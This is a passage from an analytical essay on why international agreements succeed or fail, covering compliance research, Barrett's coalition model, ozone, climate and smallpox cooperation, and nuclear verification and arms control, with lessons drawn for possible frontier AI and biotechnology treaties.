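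George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered them in 1996, in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They argued that compliance is high because most treaties require little. Almost every driver would obey a speed limit of 300 kilometres an hour, but it would have no effect on traffic. The important measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how much it changes what countries would otherwise have done. A deeper treaty usually gives each country more to gain by cheating, so it needs stronger enforcement. In the prisoner's dilemma table above, a penalty above 2 was enough to deter racing. If a stricter agreement raised the reward for racing alone from 5 to 8, the penalty would have to exceed 5.

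The two accounts fit different kinds of breach. A poor country may fail to report an outbreak because it has no laboratory able to identify the disease, and a fine would not fix that. Technical assistance, in turn, would not stop a great power from hiding a weapons programme. An agreement on frontier AI would bind mostly rich and capable states, which could hardly claim they were unable to comply, though they might well disagree in good faith about what a vague limit on "dangerous" models covers. Incapacity is a more plausible excuse in biotechnology, where many more countries matter.

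The meta-analysis appears to support Downs and his colleagues, since enforcement showed a benefit while information sharing and oversight did not. The small number of cases weakens that support, and so does selection. Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already mean to keep, in which case enforcement is partly a sign of serious intent. A treaty may also need more than penalties. Hoffman and a colleague, John-Arne Røttingen, proposed in 2015 that treaties with social aims need incentives that match their members' interests, institutions that promote compliance or punish breaches, and well-funded groups that press for action. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* uses this list to explain why a voluntary code on recruiting foreign health workers had achieved so little. Most of the officials and other informants in four rich countries said the code had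 led to no significant change in policy, both after 11 months and after four years.

### What later research adds

More recent work supports the result for trade but suggests it is less uniform. In *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a working paper that had not been peer reviewed, Campos, Larch and colleagues (2025) conducted a meta-analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers on the WTO and GATT. They found a positive and statistically significant average effect on trade, but the estimates varied widely in size and even in direction, and the results depended heavily on study design. Since estimates vary this much even for the best-studied treaties in the world, findings from the smaller literatures on security and the environment deserve considerable caution.

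Publication bias may also inflate the apparent benefits, because journals are more likely to accept papers that find an effect. The economists Drabek and Iwasaki tested for this in 1,099 estimates of how international agreements affect foreign investment. At first, every type of agreement seemed to increase investment. After they corrected for publication bias, the effect remained for all types except investment treaties with many members. It remained for investment treaties between two countries, so the number of parties can matter even when the subject is the same.

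After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater argued in the journal *Nature* that most environmental treaties have been ineffective and that many were designed for more manageable problems. They call the result "institutional paralysis", according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*. This is the judgement of two specialists and does not supply the missing measurements of how well treaties work.

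Specialists also disagree about how to define an effective environmental treaty. *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, a review of 20 years of research, notes that some scholars judge a treaty by whether it solved the problem, while others look at its outputs or at changes in behaviour. It also describes a distinction between benign problems, in which countries want the same thing, and malign ones, in which their interests diverge. Some researchers class ozone depletion as benign for the European Community, which met its targets quickly. Chloride pollution in shared rivers is malign, because upstream and downstream countries want different things. The average effectiveness of treaties across both kinds of problem is therefore a poor guide to how well they work on either kind.

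### From the average to an agreement between rivals

The meta-analysis leaves out some of the best-known cases of cooperation and arms control. It covers only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union. It also excludes the campaign that eradicated smallpox, because that was not a treaty. According to Down To Earth, the treaties it covers include the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, the Convention against Torture and the European Convention on Human Rights.

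Human rights treaties are an especially poor guide to a deal between rivals. They concern how a government treats its own people, so other countries lose little directly when that government breaks its word and have little reason to retaliate. In an AI agreement between the United States and China, each side's main concern would be what the other was doing, and a violation would threaten the other side directly, giving it a strong motive to respond. Studies of the Convention against Torture also contradict each other. One found that countries were less likely to torture a year after signing, and another found that signing made torture more likely.

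Trade is closer in that respect, since a country whose exports face an illegal tariff can impose one of its own. But tariffs are public and a few months of lost sales seldom have permanent effects, whereas a country might break an AI agreement in secret and gain a lasting advantage. The success of trade treaties is therefore encouraging only for AI agreements whose violations would be visible and reversible.

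Poirier and Hoffman found a "suggestive" pattern in which treaties had smaller effects when more countries negotiated them, perhaps because large groups dilute the text until everyone can accept it. In the interview with Nautilus, Poirier said that forums of about five countries or fewer did better. This is encouraging for a deal among two or three powers, but the evidence is not strong. One of the best performers was the Treaty of Asunción, which four South American countries signed to create a common market, so small groups may do better partly because some of their treaties are about trade.

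The effect of treaties against rare catastrophes is hard to measure, and more studies would not easily solve this. Suppose a disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year and a treaty cuts this to 0.5 per cent. The chance of 20 years without a disaster is about 82 per cent without the treaty and 90 per cent with it. Twenty years without a disaster would therefore be only weak evidence that the treaty worked, even if it had halved the risk. Statistical studies work best on things that happen often, such as trade and arrests, so they could miss most of the value of an agreement meant to prevent an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI.

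The record justifies doubting that a treaty outside trade with many members and no penalties will measurably change behaviour, unless there is specific evidence that it will. The meta-analysis averaged estimated effects and did not count successes, so "mostly failed" cannot be converted into a percentage chance that an AI treaty would fail. For an agreement between a few rivals who can watch and hurt one another, the average should count for less than what each side gives up, what it can see and how it can respond.

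## How agreements get countries to join: ozone, climate and smallpox

Even a well-designed treaty achieves little if the countries that matter stay outside it. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett models treaties that no outside authority can enforce, and predicts that few countries will join when there is much to gain from cooperating. Yet every country joined the ozone treaty, and smallpox has been eradicated.

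### A model of who joins

A version of Barrett's model with round numbers shows the difficulty. Each of 100 identical countries can make one unit of effort, such as a fixed cut in pollution. A country that makes the effort loses 10, and every country, including that one, gains 3. Acting alone therefore brings a net loss of 7, so without an agreement nobody acts. If all 100 acted, each would gain 300 and lose 10, a net gain of 290.

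Each country decides whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, while outsiders look after themselves.

| Members | Group's gain from one unit | Do members act? | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | No | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | Yes | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 15 | Yes | 5 | 15 |
| 100 | 300 | Yes | 290 | – |

A coalition of three does nothing, because a unit that costs one member 10 brings the group only 9. A coalition of four acts, and no member wants to leave, because the other three would then stop and the leaver's earnings would fall from 2 to 0. A fifth country would earn 5 by joining but already earns 12 outside, so the coalition stays at four. The world gets 1,160 of a possible 29,000, or 4 per cent.

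A threat by all 100 countries to stop if any one of them left would not be believable. A country that leaves saves 10 and loses 3. The other 99 still earn 287 each by carrying on and would earn nothing by stopping, so they would tolerate the free rider. In the coalition of four, the threat is believable because the three remaining members would each lose 1 by carrying on.

Repeated dealings help countries cooperate, but only up to a point. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, assumed that countries act rationally as a group as well as individually, which rules out punishments that they would all prefer to call off. He proved a conjecture by the economist Mancur Olson that only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation. The limit varies with the problem, from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

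Large coalitions tend to form when there is little to gain from cooperating. If each unit of effort gave every country 0.15 instead of 3, a coalition would need 67 members before action was worthwhile, and that would be its stable size. But full cooperation would then be worth only 5 to each country. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, describe this pattern as the consensus among researchers but note that it came from examples with particular formulas. Membership can also grow without much benefit to the environment. In the basic model behind *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade*, at most three countries sign. Adding ordinary trade between countries can make the coalition much larger, but without correspondingly deeper cuts in emissions.

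In the model, countries are all alike and can reward or punish one another only by changing their own effort. Negotiators can exploit differences between countries and use other rewards and penalties, and the governments that wrote the ozone treaty had both options.

### How the ozone treaty changed the payoffs

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators, foams and spray cans, destroy ozone. Chemists predicted the damage in the 1970s, and some governments had phased out CFC spray cans by 1980, according to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments adopted the Montreal Protocol two years later.

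The United States had reason to act whatever other countries did. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that complying with the protocol would cost the country about $21 billion. It put the benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths far into the future, at about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone and $3.6 trillion if others joined. Even if the agency had greatly overestimated the benefits, they would have exceeded the costs. In the model, the United States is like a country that gains more than 10 from its own unit of effort and so would act without an agreement.

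Industry was also easier to win over than it would be in climate policy. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the American company DuPont alone made about a quarter. These companies could develop and sell the replacements, so a ban threatened one of their products but not their whole business. A worldwide ban also protected them from foreign competitors that might otherwise have kept selling the cheaper CFCs.

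Some countries might still have preferred to stay out, buy cheap CFCs and benefit from the ozone layer that others protected. The protocol restricted members' trade with non-members in CFCs and in some products containing them. Suppose in the model that each member's restrictions reduce an outsider's payoff by 0.2. An outsider saves 7 by staying out, so it does better to join once there are more than 35 members. Below that point the coalition shrinks back towards four, and above it every country wants to be a member. The protocol also took effect only after at least 11 countries, representing two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. This assured early members that they would not be acting alone, and meant that the trade restrictions had some effect from the start.

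Poorer countries had contributed little to ozone depletion and had less money to address it. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 its members created the Multilateral Fund to help them switch to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In the model, payments can bring in countries that trade restrictions alone do not. If a poor country values each unit of effort at only 1, joining leaves it 9 worse off. With 40 members, the trade restrictions leave an outsider 8 worse off, so the country still stays out. Adding a payment of 2 would be enough to bring it in.

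These conditions arrived together, so nobody can say how much each contributed, and Anomaly's doubts about crediting the treaty's design remain. The effect of the trade restrictions is also hard to judge, because restrictions that work as a threat rarely have to be imposed.

### What happened to the ozone layer

By November 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) reports in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* that the quantity of those substances above Antarctica has fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

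Those dates come from a 2022 scientific assessment. The core report of the next one, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is due at the end of 2026. A study published in *Nature Communications* in April 2026 projects a slower recovery because the protocol exempts chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators had expected feedstock use to decline and only about 0.5 per cent of production to leak. Feedstock use instead rose 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 per cent leaked, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that this could delay recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, the date would be 2066, so the study evidently uses a different measure of recovery from the one behind WMO's 2040 date.

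A single year's ozone hole is a poor guide to whether the treaty is working. Ozone loss peaked at 36.7 million tons in 2025, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the largest in a decade because the polar vortex, a ring of cold winds around Antarctica, was unusually strong. The atmospheric scientist Paul Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had remained at their peak (The Pulse of NH, *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026).

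The treaty has also survived serious cheating. CFC-11 was widely used in foam, and by 2010 countries were reporting almost no production of it. In 2018, US government scientists showed that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012. Measurements in South Korea and Japan traced roughly half of the increase, and possibly more, to eastern China. Chinese authorities took action against illegal production, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Factories could not hide their emissions from atmospheric measurements, but more than five years passed between the start of the rise and its announcement. The delay was tolerable because damage to the ozone layer built up slowly.

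Monitoring remains patchy. Factories can release HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, as a by-product, and air measurements show more of it than countries report. The Ozone Secretariat reports that in November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more research. They could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations, many of which would have been in the Global South.

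Money has also become tighter. The parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund in 2027–2029, including $335 million left over from earlier years, down from a record $965 million for the previous three years. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had estimated that the fund would need $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat considers the agreed sum adequate.

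The Montreal Protocol's rules can change faster than those of most treaties. A two-thirds majority that includes a majority of both rich and poor members can tighten the schedule for a substance the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member without new ratification. Adding a new substance requires an amendment. Governments adopted one in 2016 to limit hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs without harming ozone but turned out to be strong greenhouse gases. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026).

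Some threats to the ozone layer remain outside the rules. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* describes simulations in which ambitious growth in rocket launches reduced ozone by 0.29 per cent, about as much as the ozone layer has recently regained per decade. With slower growth, the loss was too small to distinguish from zero.

### Why climate agreements attract weaker commitments

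Cutting greenhouse gases is closer to the unmodified model. Fossil fuels are used in transport, heating, industry and farming, which makes them much harder to replace than CFCs.

The Kyoto Protocol, adopted in 1997, set binding targets for industrialised countries but none for developing ones, including China and India. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Canada ratified it, but its emissions rose well above its target. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30 per cent. Because this penalty applied to future targets, a country could escape it by refusing those targets or leaving the protocol. Canada announced its withdrawal in 2011, saying it would otherwise have to spend about C$14 billion on emissions credits. Japan and Russia stayed in the protocol but declined targets for the second period.

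Kyoto had no trade restrictions to make leaving expensive. Restrictions like those of the ozone treaty would have been hard to design, because manufacturers use fossil energy to make almost everything. Banning goods made with fossil fuels would stop most trade and hurt the countries imposing the ban, whereas a ban on goods made with CFCs affects only a few products.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country choose its own target and imposes no penalty for a weak pledge or a missed one. In terms of the model, it expanded membership by requiring little of members, and almost every country joined. The United States left in 2020, returned in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

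Governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below 2°C and try for 1.5°C, but their pledges fall short of that. Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports the latest projections from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Warming by 2100 would reach 2.8°C under current policies and 2.6°C if countries keep their pledges. It would be about 2.1°C if they also met their net-zero targets, most of which are decades away. To limit the overshoot of 1.5°C as far as UNEP thinks possible, emissions would have to fall 45 per cent between 2025 and 2035, but present pledges would cut them by 11 to 15 per cent.

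The UNEP text in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026) puts the shortfall in 2035 at 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of current emissions, even if countries carry out the pledges they made conditional on outside help. The gap between pledges and actual policies has narrowed, but largely because UNEP stopped counting the American pledge when the United States withdrew, according to the Mail & Guardian.

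The Paris Agreement may still have done some good. When governments adopted it, projected warming was 3 to 3.5°C, according to Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. Balkan Green Energy News' *By the end of the century, the planet will be 2.8°C warmer* reports that UNEP credits the agreement with a key part in the decline since then. Solar and wind power have spread faster than even optimistic forecasts, and UNEP sees evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. Regular pledges and reviews may have encouraged those policies by giving campaigners and investors commitments to hold governments to.

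It is much harder to show that governments would have done less without Paris. Solar power was becoming cheaper before 2015, and countries have other reasons to want it, such as cleaner air and less imported fuel. If the cost of a unit of effort in the model fell from 10 to 2, every country would act without an agreement, because its own benefit of 3 would exceed the cost. Someone who looked only at falling emissions could mistake this for a treaty's success.

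The projections change from year to year. In 2025 the estimate of warming under full pledges fell from 2.6–2.8°C to 2.3–2.5°C. But 0.1°C of the drop came from a change of method, and the coming American withdrawal was expected to cancel another 0.1°C, so UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) concluded that the new pledges had "barely moved the needle". In 2026 the estimate rose again to 2.6°C. Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, attributed the rise to the American exit and to upward revisions of past emissions, according to NDTV's *World On Track For 2.6 Degrees Celsius Warming This Century* (2026).

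The Paris Agreement probably deserves some, but not all, of the credit for the fall since 2015. It could not stop the United States, a major emitter, from reversing course. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's.

### Smallpox: when every country has to succeed

Smallpox killed about 300 million people in the twentieth century. A country could protect itself by vaccinating its population, but it had to keep doing so as long as the virus survived anywhere. Eradication would let every country stop vaccinating, but only if every country eliminated the virus.

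This changes the incentive to free ride. Suppose that eliminating the disease costs each of 100 countries 10 and saves each of them 30, but only if all succeed. Once the other 99 have done it, the last country gains 20 by finishing the job and nothing by holding back. If war raises its cost to 100, it will no longer act for a benefit of 30, but the others can cover the missing 70 for less than 1 each and still come out far ahead, though they might argue over who should pay.

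The actual costs and benefits of eradicating smallpox were similarly lopsided. The intensified campaign, which began in 1967, cost about $300 million, roughly a third of it from international sources. Eradication has since saved more than $1 billion a year. In the late 1960s, the United States had no smallpox but spent about $150 million a year on vaccination and quarantine, more than the entire international contribution to the campaign.

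The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide in 1958, and the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal the next year. Progress was slow until 1967, when WHO gave the programme a proper budget and put the American doctor Donald Henderson in charge. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine, and the United States provided money and specialists. The two countries cooperated during the Cold War even though the Soviet military was secretly developing smallpox as a weapon. Neither had to give up a military advantage to take part, and each could protect its own citizens by helping poor countries eliminate the disease.

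Eradicating smallpox was manageable because the disease had no animal host, its rash made cases easy to recognise, and one dose of a heat-stable vaccine gave long protection. Health workers could therefore search for cases and vaccinate the people around them instead of vaccinating everyone. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

Polio shows how much these conditions matter. In 1988, governments launched a global campaign to eradicate it by 2000. Cases of paralysis from wild poliovirus have since fallen by more than 99 per cent, from an estimated 350,000 a year, and two of the virus's three types have been eradicated. The third was still circulating in Afghanistan and Pakistan in 2025.

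Only about one polio infection in 200 causes paralysis, so the virus can spread widely before anyone notices. Children need several doses of vaccine. The oral vaccine contains a weakened live virus, which can mutate in poorly vaccinated communities and start new outbreaks. Conflict and distrust have kept vaccinators away from some of the children who most need them. Militants in Pakistan have killed health workers, and suspicion grew after the CIA used a sham vaccination campaign against another disease in its search for Osama bin Laden.

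Countries that have already eliminated polio also remain at risk during the last stage of eradication. Africa was certified free of wild polio in 2020, but in 2021 a strain linked to Pakistan paralysed a child in Malawi. Eradicating polio would also save countries less than eradicating smallpox did, because many would keep vaccinating in case the oral vaccine or a laboratory started a new outbreak.

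### Which conditions AI and biotechnology share

Frontier AI, like CFCs, has few producers, and members of an agreement could withhold chips from outsiders much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs. But AI has no cheap, safer substitute that would let companies keep their profits. As with climate, one large country that leaves an agreement can undo much of what the others achieve.

Dangerous biotechnology is closer to smallpox, and rich countries have a similar selfish reason to pay for safety in poorer ones. But knowledge of how to make a pathogen cannot be eradicated as the smallpox virus was, so the payments would have to continue indefinitely, with no final saving to help justify them.

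## How rivals have limited nuclear weapons

Governments gave up little of military value when they banned CFCs or eradicated smallpox. Nuclear weapons are a harder test of restraint, because many states have wanted them and those that have them treat them as the ultimate protection against attack. Even so, only nine states have nuclear weapons, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen by more than 80 per cent since the mid-1980s. Two sets of agreements contributed to this, one to stop nuclear weapons spreading and the other to limit American and Soviet arsenals, but both were in serious trouble by the end of 2026.

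### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it officially offered to give them up. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, trace the offer to a State Department report that the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer and other consultants drafted that March. The consultants doubted that inspections alone would be enough, so they proposed that a UN agency control the world's uranium and other bomb materials and run every nuclear activity with a military use, while countries kept their power stations. The agency would spread its plants among several countries so that no side would end up with all of them if the scheme collapsed. The consultants also thought that nuclear fuel could be "denatured" so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which is technically impossible.

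Bernard Baruch, the financier whom President Harry Truman chose to present the plan to the United Nations, made it tougher. The consultants had relied more on cooperation than on immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch wanted swift and certain punishment of violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet raw materials, and the United States would hand over its bombs only at the end.

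The Soviet Union objected to this order because once the Americans knew where its uranium and nuclear plants were, they could abandon the plan and keep their bombs, or attack the plants. Soviet officials also expected the United States and its allies to dominate any UN agency, and without a veto the Soviet Union could not block the agency's decisions. The US commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, compared the plan to a card game in which the Soviet Union had to show its only two cards before the Americans decided whether to keep playing. The Soviet counterproposal reversed the order. Countries would destroy all atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, and each would punish violators under its own laws. In December 1946, ten countries voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it.

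Zaidi and Dafoe call the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and that removing one would probably not have prevented it. Stalin had committed his country to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors on Soviet soil. Many American officials wanted the bomb to offset the Soviet army in Europe and expected their monopoly, which ended in August 1949, to last for many years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed diplomacy would have been enough, and think agreement would have needed very different circumstances, such as equal military power or a more accommodating successor to Stalin.

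Zaidi and Dafoe also find some encouragement in the episode. Fear of the bomb, soon after a terrible war, turned a proposal that would normally have looked naive into official policy, though much of the support was shallow or cynical. They caution that this is a single case and that historians know less about the Soviet side. It is therefore uncertain what Stalin might have accepted, although his delegate Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

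### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

Governments later settled for a more modest bargain, the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. The five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons but promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons and gained access to civilian nuclear technology in return. Any member can leave on three months' notice. The treaty has 191 parties, but India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

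The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that members without nuclear weapons keep their promise not to acquire them. It concentrates on highly enriched uranium and plutonium because obtaining one of them is the hardest step in making a bomb, according to a book excerpted in AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*. Each country declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors audit the declarations.

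Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships out 260 kg. It should have 540 kg left. If inspectors measure only 530 kg, the missing 10 kg is more than the 8 kg that the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. Somebody may have taken it, or the measurements may be slightly wrong. At a plant that handled 8,000 kg a year, a 1 per cent error would amount to 80 kg, so inspectors also rely on cameras and seals. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a bomb's worth of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within about a month, to give other governments time to respond.

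An audit of declared material can miss a programme that a country never declared. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited declared buildings at its main nuclear site while Iraqi scientists worked on a bomb in other buildings there. Inspectors discovered the extent of the programme only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it must declare more of their activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. They must also admit inspectors to more places, often at a day's notice or less, and let them take swabs that can reveal traces of enriched uranium. More than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force, but it remains voluntary.

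The IAEA cannot punish a country that cheats. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) explains that the agency can only report its findings and make recommendations to governments and the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

### Why there are nine nuclear states

In 1960 John F. Kennedy, then running for president, warned that 10, 15 or 20 countries might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. In 1963 he said that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 countries with nuclear weapons. Nine countries have them today: the five recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, plus India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built bombs and dismantled them, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons they had inherited from the Soviet Union. Most developed countries could now build a bomb, so Kennedy's fears about capacity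 were reasonable, but far fewer have chosen to build one than he expected.

Researchers have offered several explanations, and each has exceptions.

| Explanation | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|
| The treaty | Sweden ended its bomb research and signed in 1968 | North Korea joined, cheated and left |
| Alliance guarantees | Japan relies on American protection | Britain and France built bombs although they were American allies |
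| Superpower pressure | The United States made South Korea and Taiwan stop their programmes | Pakistan built a bomb despite American sanctions |
| Cost and difficulty | Libya spent decades trying without success | North Korea succeeded despite its poverty |

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has had less effect than its long membership list suggests, because many members did not want a bomb. South Africa, Argentina and Brazil joined only after ending their weapons programmes. But the treaty probably strengthened other restraints on the spread of nuclear weapons. If a country wants a bomb only if its neighbour gets one, inspections can reassure it that the neighbour is not building one. Inspections also gave the United States evidence to use against allies tempted to cheat, and the treaty gave suppliers common rules for exports.

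The two superpowers also shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from others. They could cooperate on this without giving up any of their own, which makes non-proliferation an easier goal than limiting the leading powers themselves.

### North Korea and Iran

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 inspectors found that its account of its plutonium did not match their samples. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Inspectors had found evidence of cheating 14 years before the test, but other governments never agreed on a response strong enough to stop the programme. A war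 could have devastated South Korea, and China did not want North Korea to collapse.

Iran has stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Wasil recounts how whistleblowers revealed a secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s and IAEA inspectors then found Iran in violation. UN sanctions led to negotiations and eventually to a deal, which took effect in 2016. Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew from the deal in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits, and Iran later exceeded them.

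Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025 and began a wider war on 28 February 2026. Before the first strikes, Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). The IAEA does not know what has happened to that uranium since, or the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. Inspectors had planned to visit the plant the next day, but the attacks prevented them, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

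The strikes on Iran damaged its ability to enrich uranium, but they also led it to shut out the inspectors who could have shown what it did next. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Two months later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). The missing information does not prove that Iran has diverted uranium, and the head of the IAEA said in October that he had seen no attempt to repair the bombed sites.

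In November Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, refused to let inspectors into the damaged sites until the war had ended for good. He said the request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked. Whether or not this was his real reason, a country under attack has grounds to fear that inspections will help its enemy.

### The trade-off between assurance and exposure

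That fear is central to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019). Inspections must reveal enough to show that a country is not cheating, but not so much that its rival gains by attacking it or starting a new arms race. If no inspection can do both, the two sides will not reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how this happens. Country B promises not to build more missiles, and country A checks. B gains 6 if it cheats unnoticed and loses 4 if A catches it. If t is the chance of being caught, B keeps its promise when

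4t ≥ 6(1 − t), or t ≥ 0.6

A earns 5 by keeping the agreement. Inspections show A where B's forces are, so an attack would earn it 2 + 4t. A therefore has no reason to attack as long as t is at most 0.75. If the inspections reveal more about B's forces, an attack would earn 2 + 6t, and the limit falls to 0.5.

| Situation | Detection needed to deter B | Highest detection at which A will not attack | Can they agree? |
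|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections reveal little about other forces | 60% | 75% | Yes |
| Inspections reveal a lot | 60% | 50% | No |
| Inspections reveal a lot, but cheating gains B only 3 | 43% | 50% | Yes |

In the third situation, the agreement might let B keep a hundred missiles instead of none, so that a few hidden ones would matter less. A complete ban can therefore be harder to verify than a generous limit. But if inspections revealed only whether B was cheating, the two countries could always reach an agreement. However much B stood to gain by cheating, a chance of detection below 100 per cent would be enough to deter it.

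Coe and Vaynman find evidence for the trade-off in the 1920s and 1930s, when the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. Battleships took years to build and spies could count them, so the powers could check compliance without inspectors. Checking land and air forces would have required inspections, and Britain feared that these would expose its shortage of military supplies. France might then have doubted Britain's promise to defend it.

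Iraq's dealings with UN inspectors after the Gulf War ended far worse. Inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that hid his weapons programmes, but that office also protected him from assassination. The CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams and was supporting attempts to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons, but after the 2003 invasion they learned that he had none.

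Coe and Vaynman show convincingly that governments worried about exposure in all these cases, but whether this worry decided the outcome is harder to show. France, for example, also wanted to preserve its superiority over Germany, and better inspection methods would not have removed that disagreement. Domestic politics matters too. Vaynman argues in a later book that leadership changes and social unrest can create openings for arms control.

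### How American and Soviet limits worked

The superpowers first got around the trade-off by limiting only what they could see from outside. Talks in 1964 on freezing nuclear forces failed, but by 1972 both countries could count missile silos by satellite. Under the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I), they froze the number of missile launchers they had and promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The limit applied to launchers and not warheads, so each country could put several warheads on one missile, and their stocks of warheads continued to grow.

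A second agreement that year, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, limited defences against missiles. A country that expected some of its missiles to get through had less need to build more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three aims of negotiation: disarmament, stability and advantage. It uses this treaty to show how the Nixon administration combined them, which suggests that rivals can sign the same agreement for different reasons.

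Satellites were less useful for monitoring smaller missiles on mobile launchers, which could move at night. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of these missiles "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, and American officials later realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their most sensitive factories either. Negotiators eventually settled on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 abolished a class of land-based missiles, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 of them. Coe and Vaynman say that Soviet leaders had also come to believe that inspections would embarrass their military without weakening it.

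Later treaties needed rules for counting warheads. START I, signed in 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so each side could estimate the other's total by counting its missiles. New START, signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It counted the warheads actually on each missile. Inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads while covers hid their design. The treaty counted each bomber as one warhead even if it could carry many, so the official totals understated what the two sides could deliver.

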